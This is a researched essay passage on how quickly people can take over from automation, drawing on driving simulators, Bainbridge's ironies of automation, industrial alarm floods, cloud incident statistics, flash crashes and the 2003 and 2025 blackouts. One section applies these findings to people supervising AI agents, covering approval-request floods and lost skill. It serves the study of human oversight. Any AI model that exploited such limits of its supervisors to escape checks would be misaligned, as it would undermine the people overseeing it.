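More realistic tasks take longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the same experiments, drivers often did not react at all when the automation failed less obviously.

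### Taking back control of a car

Research on self-driving cars has produced a lot of data on people taking over from a machine. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. Then a warning sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies showed what made the difference:

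- Holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds.
- A sound or vibration saved about 1.4 seconds compared with a purely visual warning, though few studies tested this.
- Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- Drivers who had more time available took about 1.4 seconds longer.

Drivers partly choose how quickly they take over. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Times from relaxed handovers therefore overstate how long people need in an emergency, but measuring only emergencies leaves out the checks that a careful driver would like to make.

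The 2.72-second average also makes drivers look faster than they are, because it leaves out participants who never reacted and includes many who had already practised in the same experiment. Accidents depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and an average gives little information about them. On the other hand, only five of the studies used real cars. Drivers may feel less danger in a simulator, and on-road studies have found faster responses.

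Newer work shows how widely individuals vary in response time. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) analysed 87 people in two simulators. Each took over eight times, after activities such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris on a phone or pretending to eat popcorn. The average for most activities was between 3 and 5 seconds, but single responses ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds. United Nations rules for one kind of motorway automation give drivers 10 seconds to take over before the car brings itself to a safe stop.

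Some fast responses were poor. At one of the two sites, only 12% of Tetris players fully stopped playing and put the phone away before they drove. Some slow responses may have been careful, because the researchers had told participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Eriksson and Stanton found a similar range, 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, when nothing urgent was happening. According to EE World, an engineering news site, the pair warned against designing ordinary handovers around times measured in emergencies.

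### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured how long drivers took to get hold of the wheel and, separately, how long they took to know what was in the next lane, since a driver can do the first without the second. In a simulator, 60 drivers aged 20 to 76 either drove by hand, watched the automation, or read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. The times below are those by which 90% of the highly distracted drivers had taken each step, so they are longer than the averages.

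| Step | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres a second. A driver who was ready to steer after 7 seconds and first checked a mirror after 13 would have covered 200 metres in between.

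Mirror glances are only an indirect sign of understanding, because drivers can look without taking anything in. The Department for Transport study also found that people rarely used their mirrors at all after a takeover request. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding more directly. They showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own.

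Giving drivers slightly more notice helps, but they still fail to check more than half of the places where a hazard might emerge. Drivers who had been playing a game looked at 29% of these places when they had four seconds before they resumed control, and 47% when they had six.

Drivers often act before they understand what is happening. Braking immediately is a precaution, but it is dangerous if the car behind is too close, and the driver can find that out only by looking.

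Roads are also a favourable case, because nearly every adult driver knows what normal traffic looks like and most of the relevant facts are visible through the windows. An operator in a chemical plant or a data centre has to work out what is happening from displays.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation can make the operator's job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants:

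1. Designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including many of the abnormal ones.
2. Operators lose their manual skill because they rarely use it. An operator who has spent months watching may correct too hard and set the process swinging.
3. They lose their knowledge of the process too. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mostly by running it. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills.
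4. They lack a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has to act on very little information.
5. Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Having a person watch the automation does not solve the problem, because a supervisor who misses a quarter of rare warnings is a poor safeguard. In Norman Mackworth's classic vigilance experiments, people missed more signals after the first half hour but still caught most of them. Bainbridge somewhat overstated such findings in citing vigilance experiments as showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it.

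An alarm can monitor a system in place of an operator, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, which operators failed to do before the North American blackout of 2003. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe is slowly leaking, a controller may keep opening a valve to hold the pressure steady, and the operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open.

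Operators cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and weighs more information than they can. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

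Her remedies depend on the time available. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. For failures that take only a few seconds, she wanted reliable automatic protection whatever the cost. If nobody could provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

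Training becomes more important as automation becomes more reliable. Frequent alarms give operators daily practice, but a plant that almost never fails has to provide that practice some other way.

Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's research. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested one of its claims, that automation can leave operators without a current picture of the situation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make a choice. The researchers varied how much control participants kept, and then the program failed.

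In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, participants with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness of the situation. Participants using automation still picked up the basic facts but were worse at understanding what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants went from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

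This suggests a better display may not be enough, since people can read the data and still not understand it. Having operators make some decisions themselves may help more, though it gives up some of automation's speed and labour savings. Navigation is a much simpler task than running a plant, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect elsewhere.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies Bainbridge described remained. It also found a new one in cloud computing, where resources had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures, which sometimes made the resulting systems less dependable.

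### Alarm floods

Control-room operators may also face alarm floods, in which alarms arrive faster than they can read and act on them. Guidance from IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, which leaves less than a minute for each on average. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

ABB, which makes industrial control systems, quotes the benchmarks in EEMUA's alarm guide, and Emerson, another manufacturer, hosts a table of typical targets:

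| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average in steady running, EEMUA | Less than 1 alarm in ten minutes |
| Average per operator, typical target | 1–2 in ten minutes |
| Average per operator that calls for action | More than 3 in ten minutes |
| First ten minutes after a major upset, EEMUA | Under 10 alarms |
| Share of time in flood, typical target | Less than 1% |

A plant can meet its target for the average alarm rate and still overwhelm its operators in an emergency. Even if alarms flood the control room only 1% of the time, that is about 88 hours a year, and those hours are likely to include the plant's worst moments.

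Alarm floods happen because engineers usually set alarms one at a time, while a fault disturbs many measurements at once. If a pump stops, the flow falls, the pressure drops, a tank upstream fills and a vessel downstream overheats. Each change sets off its own alarm, and automatic equipment that responds to the fault may set off more. A reading that hovers around its limit can trigger the same alarm repeatedly.

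In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

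Besides a flood of alarms, the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so they believed it had closed when it was stuck open. Another instrument led them to think the reactor's cooling system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They closed a backup valve about two hours and twenty minutes into the accident, after a supervisor had arrived for the next shift. Much of the reactor core melted.

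Closing the backup valve was quick and easy once someone suspected the leak. The crew had been busy throughout, acting on a mistaken explanation, so faster reactions would not have helped them.

In July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, and liquid built up in a vessel. About five hours later, the vessel overfilled and the escaping material exploded. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout those hours. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. This is about 25 times the rate that counts as a flood. Even if they split the alarms equally, each operator had less than five seconds per alarm.

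Here too, the instruments misled the operators. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a control valve that the control system showed as open when it was shut, and screens that gave no overview of the process. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Hours of alarms were reason enough to stop the unit as a precaution, even if the operators did not understand every alarm.

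Better alarm design has not removed these problems. In a presentation summary that EEMUA published in March 2026, British regulators wrote that their inspections often find poor prioritisation and operators who misunderstand alarms or are unsure what to do about them.

### Trained crews

Response times from volunteers in car simulators may be a poor guide to those of nuclear operators, who train for years, work in teams and follow written procedures. The participants in most driving experiments are not professionals. The difference in training is a reasonable concern, since a single earlier takeover made drivers about a second faster.

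Studies of licensed crews suggest that training helps but that crews still differ widely in how quickly they respond. On a research simulator in Halden, Norway, 14 licensed nuclear crews had to deal with a burst tube in a steam generator, an accident that crews practise. They took about 10 to 21 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged generator. The researchers then combined the burst tube with a broken steam line and removed the radiation readings that normally reveal which generator is leaking. The same crews took about 20 to 45 minutes.

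The crews spent much of that time following procedures and operating equipment, so the figures include more than diagnosis. But a misleading set of signals roughly doubled the response time of people who knew the plant well. The slowest crew took more than 30 minutes, which is how long British nuclear plants are expected to stay safe without operator action.

Expertise can also change what people do before a failure. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real Dutch traffic jams in late 2024. Each sat in the back of a car at a dummy steering wheel while a hidden driver imitated an automated system. The assessors kept scanning the traffic and took control 43 times without a request from the system, often to prevent a conflict they saw coming.

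Early intervention of this kind can matter more than a fast reaction. However, the researchers had asked the assessors to monitor the system and think aloud, which would keep most people attentive. The experiment shows what experts can do when they are trying for an hour or so, but it is weaker evidence of how they would perform on their hundredth journey with nothing to do. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover request to watch the road ahead as much as they would in normal driving.

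### Supervising AI agents

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post by a software practitioner, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a person watches for mistakes. The post gives no measurements to support the comparison, and some parts of it fit better than others.

Operators of automated systems lose practice and lose track of the system's current state, and the same should largely be true of programmers who supervise AI agents. A programmer who has stopped writing code will find it harder to repair an agent's code, and one who steps in after an agent has changed 40 files has to read them first. An agent can describe its work in plain language, which the control computers of 1983 could not, but a person still has to read the description, and several agents can produce text much faster than anyone can read it.

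Requests for approval could also create something like an alarm flood. If one person supervises 20 agents and each asks for approval every ten minutes, the supervisor gets 20 requests in that time, twice the usual threshold for a flood. That threshold comes from industrial plants. Approving a routine email takes less thought than responding to a pressure alarm, but approving a change to a company's payment system may take far more.

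Checking adds work even when the supervisor can keep up. Bainbridge described an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. A company that asks employees to review every step an agent takes may duplicate work in the same way.

The comparison with driving is too pessimistic for agents that can safely pause while someone reads the logs, because a car at motorway speed keeps moving while its driver looks around. The takeover experiments apply more closely to agents that run a live service or deal with outsiders who won't wait.

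### Failures that no one has seen before

Researchers must choose a simulator fault in advance. It can surprise the participants, as at Halden, but the researchers know what is wrong and that the controls can deal with it. Bainbridge wrote that "unknown faults cannot be simulated." A new failure may have no correct procedure, and the operators may lack the instruments to recognise it.

Response times measured in simulators probably underestimate how long operators would take to diagnose a new failure. A precautionary stop needs no diagnosis, but operators still have to suspect that something is wrong, and an unfamiliar failure may not trigger any alarm.

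Experiments can also undervalue what people contribute in such cases. If researchers score participants against a planned response, an operator who pauses to question the readings or tries something else looks slow or mistaken. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers usually treat this variability as a weakness to control, although their training, procedures and automation would not work without it. Operators can adapt when the plan does not fit, which is a reason to keep them involved in unfamiliar failures, but this does not show how quickly they will find an answer.

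Bainbridge thought training for the unknown should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. A trainer can give operators a rare fault they have never seen and let them practise reasoning from what they know about the plant. This may make them better at dealing with surprises, but they can only practise on faults the trainer has thought of.

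## Statistics on detection and repair times

Large operators log thousands of real incidents, which include the surprises that simulators leave out. The logs show how long people took to respond, but rarely how long they had to act, because engineers seldom record the moment after which stopping a failure would no longer have helped. Research on stock markets fills part of this gap by measuring how long some failures take from start to finish.

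### Incidents in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's engineers record each incident's description, cause, severity and remedy in a central database. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues searched this database for incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in services that run generative AI models. They took incidents recorded under such a service and added others with words like "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, which they compared with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

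| Measure | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents from monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in arbitrary units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate. Microsoft keeps the actual times confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a typical incident took ten minutes or ten hours. The incidents occurred in services that host AI models, and their causes included worn-out processors and wrong settings. The figures are therefore little evidence about failures that AI agents cause by their own actions.

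In its *Incident Metrics*, GitLab, which hosts code for software developers, sets a target of under 30 minutes for average time to mitigation. It also aims to mitigate more than 80% of its severe incidents within that time, but its engineers may take longer in practice.

Monitors usually look for errors and slow responses, but an AI model can return a useless or harmful answer without raising an error. Users, rather than monitors, often notice these failures. Bad answers and faulty content filters made up 14.5% of the severe AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap in detection may have narrowed since 2024.

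Even a suitable monitor can be slow to detect a failure. One of Microsoft's monitors raises an incident when more than 4% of a service's calls have failed over the past 60 minutes. Suppose calls arrive at a steady rate and none were failing before. If every call starts to fail, the monitor reaches its threshold after about two and a half minutes. If 8% fail, it takes half an hour, and a fault that affects 3% of calls never sets it off. Engineers could lower the threshold or shorten the period, but they would spend more time on false alarms.

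Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor had detected the incident or a written troubleshooting guide was available. In one case, the monitor's alert included a message that an application's secret keys had expired, so the engineers had almost nothing left to diagnose. Monitors sent 90.7% of the incidents they detected to the right team at the first attempt. Of the AI incidents that people reported, 14.3% had to change teams.

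Chen and colleagues conclude that monitors and guides can speed up mitigation considerably. Their comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because engineers write monitors and guides for failures they have seen or can foresee, and those would be quicker to fix anyway.

**Mitigation.** Engineers often stop the harm before they repair the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all the severe AI incidents by changing code. In 22.4%, they improvised a remedy, such as limiting requests from a customer who was overloading the service. In another 15.2%, they returned to an earlier version or setting, which can work before anyone knows the cause. A further 19.7% ended when the service recovered by itself.

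Time to mitigate also depends on the priority engineers give an incident. Low-severity AI incidents took the longest to mitigate because engineers left many of them for later. A long time to mitigate may therefore mean that the problem was hard or that nobody thought it was urgent.

Researchers outside these companies can usually study only the incident reports that companies choose to publish. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tools that diagnose and mitigate incidents, contains 950 public reports from five cloud systems. The software company Atlassian supplied 429 of them, and Microsoft's Azure supplied 120. An average repair time for the whole collection would largely reflect Atlassian's incidents and its willingness to report them.

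### Why average repair time misleads

Many companies summarize their incidents with a single figure, the mean time to repair. Dark Reading traces this measure to manufacturing, where it was the average time to repair a failed part. Physical parts wear out in fairly predictable ways, so their repair times were consistent enough for an average to be useful. Software incidents vary much more in length, and the few that last far longer than the rest dominate the average.

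Suppose a company has ten incidents in three months, nine lasting 20 minutes and one lasting 20 hours. The average is 138 minutes. The company then buys tools that make every incident 10% shorter. If two of the next ten incidents are long, the average rises to about 230 minutes. If each incident has a one-in-ten chance of being long, the average would rise about a quarter of the time, even though the tools shortened every incident.

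In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Štěpán Davidovič examined this problem using incident records from three companies. In each simulation, he drew two groups of incident durations from one company's records, shortened every duration in one group by 10%, and compared the groups' averages. The shortened group had the longer average in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The records held 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents respectively, according to slides published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. The third company's rate was probably lowest because averages vary less when they cover more incidents.

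Davidovič concluded that average repair times are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends. The same problem affects claims about AI. If a company's average repair time changes the year after it adopts AI agents, one or two unusually long incidents may be the cause.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects companies' public incident reports. Its first annual analysis, in 2021, covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations and found incident durations so skewed that an average did not represent them well, according to ITOps Times. The second covered nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies, according to Verica. A larger collection makes averages less sensitive to chance, but it cannot correct for incidents that companies never made public.

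The difference that Chen and colleagues found at Microsoft is also unlikely to be due to chance, because their sample was large. A small share of neglected incidents could still account for much of the difference, although AI incidents took longer than others at every severity level.

The median time is steadier than the average, but it gives no information about the longest incidents, when people may have been in the most trouble. The share of failures still doing harm after 30 or 60 minutes would be a better measure of whether people are running out of time. GitLab tracks both limits and wants the number of incidents that take more than an hour to mitigate to fall towards zero.

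Measures of duration can't show what people were doing during an incident. Courtney Nash, who led the VOID analysis, points out in the USENIX slides that two incidents of the same length can involve very different amounts of surprise and uncertainty. In one two-hour outage, engineers may know the cause within minutes and spend the rest of the time waiting for servers to restart, so faster servers would help. In another, they may spend nearly all of the two hours with no idea what is wrong, and faster servers would make little difference.

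### Price jumps too fast for people

Stock markets provide the best statistics on events that end before anyone can respond, because exchanges keep a record of every trade.

In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson, then at the University of Miami, and his colleagues reported finding 18,520 crashes and spikes in stock price records from January 2006 to February 2011. Each lasted less than 1,500 milliseconds, and there were about 14 per trading day. According to io9's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*, which includes an interview with Johnson, a stock's price had to tick at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8% to be counted. For example, a share that fell from $50.00 to $49.50 in half a second, through a dozen successively lower prices, would count.

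The number of events rose sharply as their duration fell below human response time. The university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), says that people need about a second to react to danger, and that even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise he is in trouble. Johnson's team interpreted the rise as an abrupt change in how the market works. They argued that on shorter time scales people cannot take part and the programs react only to each other.

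They attributed the events to crowds of similar algorithms. A program that has to act within milliseconds has time only for simple rules, and there are so few of these that many programs use the same one. For example, if they all expect a price to keep moving in the same direction, a small fall can make them all sell at once. The team built a mathematical model of this crowding and concluded that neither market regulations nor mistaken trades were responsible.

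Later research supports the existence of these events much more strongly than it supports this explanation. If the explanation were right, it would be a worrying precedent for AI agents, because agents that share an underlying model may also make the same choice at the same moment.

### Crowds of algorithms or single large orders

The speed of a crash does not show that many machines caused it. A person can enter one very large sell order, and the exchange's computers will match it with waiting buyers, from the highest price down, within milliseconds. The price then falls in many small steps, even though only one trader decided to sell.

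Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, raised a similar objection to an early version of Johnson's study. The 5,140 events they examined, from four especially volatile months, lasted 413 milliseconds on average. About 68% began with an intermarket sweep order, which lets a trader buy or sell immediately on one exchange even if another is showing a better price. The trader has to take the best price on each of the other exchanges at the same time, but US rules did not protect the next-best prices there, so an order could run through worse and worse prices on one exchange while better ones were still available elsewhere.

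Golub and colleagues blamed the rules and the division of trading among many exchanges. They still suspected that the orders came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade at very high speed, because ordinary investors could not use this order type. They disagreed with Johnson more about how the crashes happened than about who was involved.

In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) looked for single orders large enough to explain the price changes. They found 5,529 events among large US companies in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one order moved the price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one order alone moved it enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. Their data recorded time only to the nearest second, so they recommended repeating the work with finer records.

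*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025), by members of the same research group, found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, each time among 100 heavily traded stocks. A third of the 2021 events happened on 28 January, nearly all of them in American Airlines shares. That week, investors who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back. Comparing yearly totals can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing average repair times.

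Henrichs and colleagues think the main cause is a temporary shortage of waiting orders, which lets even a modest trade move the price a long way. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, and most events came shortly after the main trading session opened or closed. They argue that it doesn't matter whether people or machines cancel the orders. But the price records they used do not identify the traders, so crowds of algorithms could still have caused some of the events.

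Researchers with information about the traders have found that fast programs can worsen a price jump they did not start. *How do participants behave during Flash events* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018), a study for Britain's financial regulator, examined 40 events on British markets. Large investment banks did most of the trading that moved prices. High-frequency traders at first traded against the movement and later joined it. In the ten events that lasted less than a second, these traders withdrew their best-priced orders and replaced them only after the pressure had eased.

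Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, likewise found no evidence that these traders trigger the jumps, but found that the traders add to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. The results depended heavily on how researchers chose which price changes to count.

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders usually steadied the price when one stock jumped, by taking the other side of the trades, but added to the pressure when several stocks jumped together. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) reports the same pattern in falling markets for firms that have formally committed to keep offering to buy and sell.

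This pattern is more relevant to cascades than Johnson's count. Fast programs may absorb many small, separate failures and still make a widespread one worse, so their good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of how they will perform in a crisis.

### When a fast event does harm

These events can't be dismissed as harmless, because prices often do not bounce back. Braun and colleagues followed each stock for 100 trades after the event. About a quarter of the prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely within the 100 trades, and about 30% regained less than a fifth of the change. Henrichs and colleagues also found that most prices stayed at or near their extreme right after the event. All 40 British events reversed by at least half within 30 minutes, because Aquilina and colleagues counted only price changes that did so.

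A large sale can move the price for good reason, so a price that stays down is not necessarily a sign of damage. The losses fall on people who trade at a bad price during the event. Someone who sells 1,000 shares at $49.50 instead of $50.00 loses $500. Other traders may also pay more for a while. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices across the market widened from 0.24% to 0.58% in the minute after an event.

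Most of the price changes were small. Braun and colleagues found that only about 1% of crashes and 2% of spikes moved the price by more than 5%, the usual limit of the price bands that now apply to large US companies. Exchanges and regulators have in effect decided to allow most such movements. People do not need to stop an event that does no serious harm, even if it happens far too fast for them to react.

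Many small events could still weaken the market as a whole. Johnson told io9 that the large number of events before the 2008 financial crash strongly suggested a connection. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) also suggests that small disruptions may build up to a large collapse. But the crisis could also have caused some of the events. Braun and colleagues found that large orders became more common during the crisis, which produced more of these events.

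Sudden price jumps remained common after Johnson's data ended. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that about a dozen still happened every day in the US stock market, so often that many traders had stopped tracking them.

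## Case reports from power grids and financial markets

Incident statistics rarely show when it became too late to stop a failure. Official investigators can often determine this for large disasters, because they can demand records and spend months putting them in order. Their accounts of two blackouts and two market failures describe a slow phase, in which trouble builds over minutes or hours and people can still change the outcome. Then comes a fast phase, in which each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to interrupt it.

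### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the power company FirstEnergy didn't know that its alarms had stopped working.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working |
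| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm for it |
| 15:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second major line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third follows |
| 15:42 | FirstEnergy's operators recognise that their computers are failing |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the cascade begins |
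| 16:13 | The cascade is largely over, with more than 500 generating units off |

The first three lines failed while carrying less than their rated load, the first at 44%, because trees had grown too tall beneath them. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller lines in the area began to overload.

The slow phase ended at 16:05:57, when a protective relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line. The line had not touched a tree, but its current was so high and its voltage so low that the relay registered the overload as a short circuit. Power shifted to longer routes through Michigan and Ontario, where relays disconnected more lines and generators. The cascade lasted about seven minutes and did most of its damage in the last three. To stop it, operators in several states and a Canadian province would have had to agree within those minutes on which customers to cut off.

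FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between losing the first line and losing Sammis–Star. The Task Force concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, but that by about 15:46 it may have been too late. The operators recognised their computer trouble only at 15:42, so they may have had about four minutes left to act.

FirstEnergy's computer staff had known of a problem much earlier. They finished restarting a failed server at 15:08 but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again. The alarms were still down. Other companies phoned the operators about lines in trouble, but the operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, just as they would if nothing were wrong.

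MISO, which oversaw the region's grids, was also poorly placed to warn them. Its software for estimating the state of the grid was not working for much of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off its automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on.

To cut off the 1,500 megawatts, the operators would have had to black out parts of two cities on purpose while their own screens showed little wrong. The choice looks easy in hindsight because 1,500 megawatts was about 2% of the 61,800 that the blackout eventually cut off.

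The cascade ended without human help because disconnected lines had separated the failing area from its neighbours and the power surges weakened with distance. Recovery was far slower. According to the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Spanish grid operators saw problems developing on 28 April 2025 and responded repeatedly, but they could not prevent a blackout. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's first blackout caused by excessive voltage.

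Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between electrical equipment without doing useful work. A long line that carries little power produces reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb reactive power to lower the voltage, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid.

The serious trouble started at 12:03, when voltage and power began to swing up and down about every 1.7 seconds, and it lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, traces the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz, which probably had a fault in its controls. Red Eléctrica worked this out only afterwards.

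During the event, the control room followed a procedure it had agreed with its French counterpart. Operators connected extra lines, cut exports to France and set a direct-current link between the countries to a constant flow. The swings had pulled the voltage as low as 375 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network, so operators also disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. The swings returned at 12:16, and a slower kind began at 12:19. Operators disconnected more reactors, connected more lines and cut exports further.

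These measures calmed the swings each time, but they made it harder to keep the voltage down. Lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive power.

At 12:22, the voltage began to climb. The operators started reconnecting reactors and decided to bring in a gas-fired power station that could help control the voltage. The station needed an hour and a half to start, so it would not have been ready until 14:00. Staff had to switch the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their total capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

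The slow phase ended less than a minute later:

- **12:32:57.** A transformer in the Granada area disconnected, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation.
- **12:33:16.** Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- **12:33:17.** A further 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces.
- **12:33:19.** The Spanish and Portuguese grids began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
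- **12:33:24.** The Spanish grid was dead, by Red Eléctrica's timing.

The collapse took 27 seconds. Protection systems disconnect generators when the voltage gets too high. According to Power Magazine, each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more generators.

Spain and Portugal also had automatic protection for the whole grid, but it was designed to disconnect customers when there was too little generation to supply them. It activated but did not prevent the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which does not lower a high voltage.

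*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a post on a Spanish legal blog, reproduces the panel's finding that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a violation on the official scale for classifying grid incidents, which requires high voltage to last 30 seconds.

The operators had just under 11 minutes to respond, counting from 12:22. They began almost immediately, so a better alarm would have saved little time. Most of the delay came from carrying out their decisions and waiting for them to take effect. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre Spain also considered manual switching too slow for such events.

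The operators also may not have fully understood the danger. According to pv magazine, the panel found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Several conventional power stations were absorbing less reactive power than they should have. Spain also let the voltage run as high as 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which generators disconnect, whereas Portugal's limit was 420. At 12:30 the voltage was rising but still within Spanish limits, so operators could tell little from the reading about how near the collapse was.

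The disconnection from France confined the blackout almost entirely to Spain and Portugal. Spain had restored nearly all its supply by seven the next morning, more than 18 hours after a collapse that took less than half a minute.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and largely recovered within half an hour. According to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, the sequence began at 2:32 pm, on a day when markets were already falling. An investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion.

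The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly it finished. At first, high-frequency traders and others bought what it sold. Around 2:41, high-frequency traders began selling heavily too, and the price fell 3% in four minutes.

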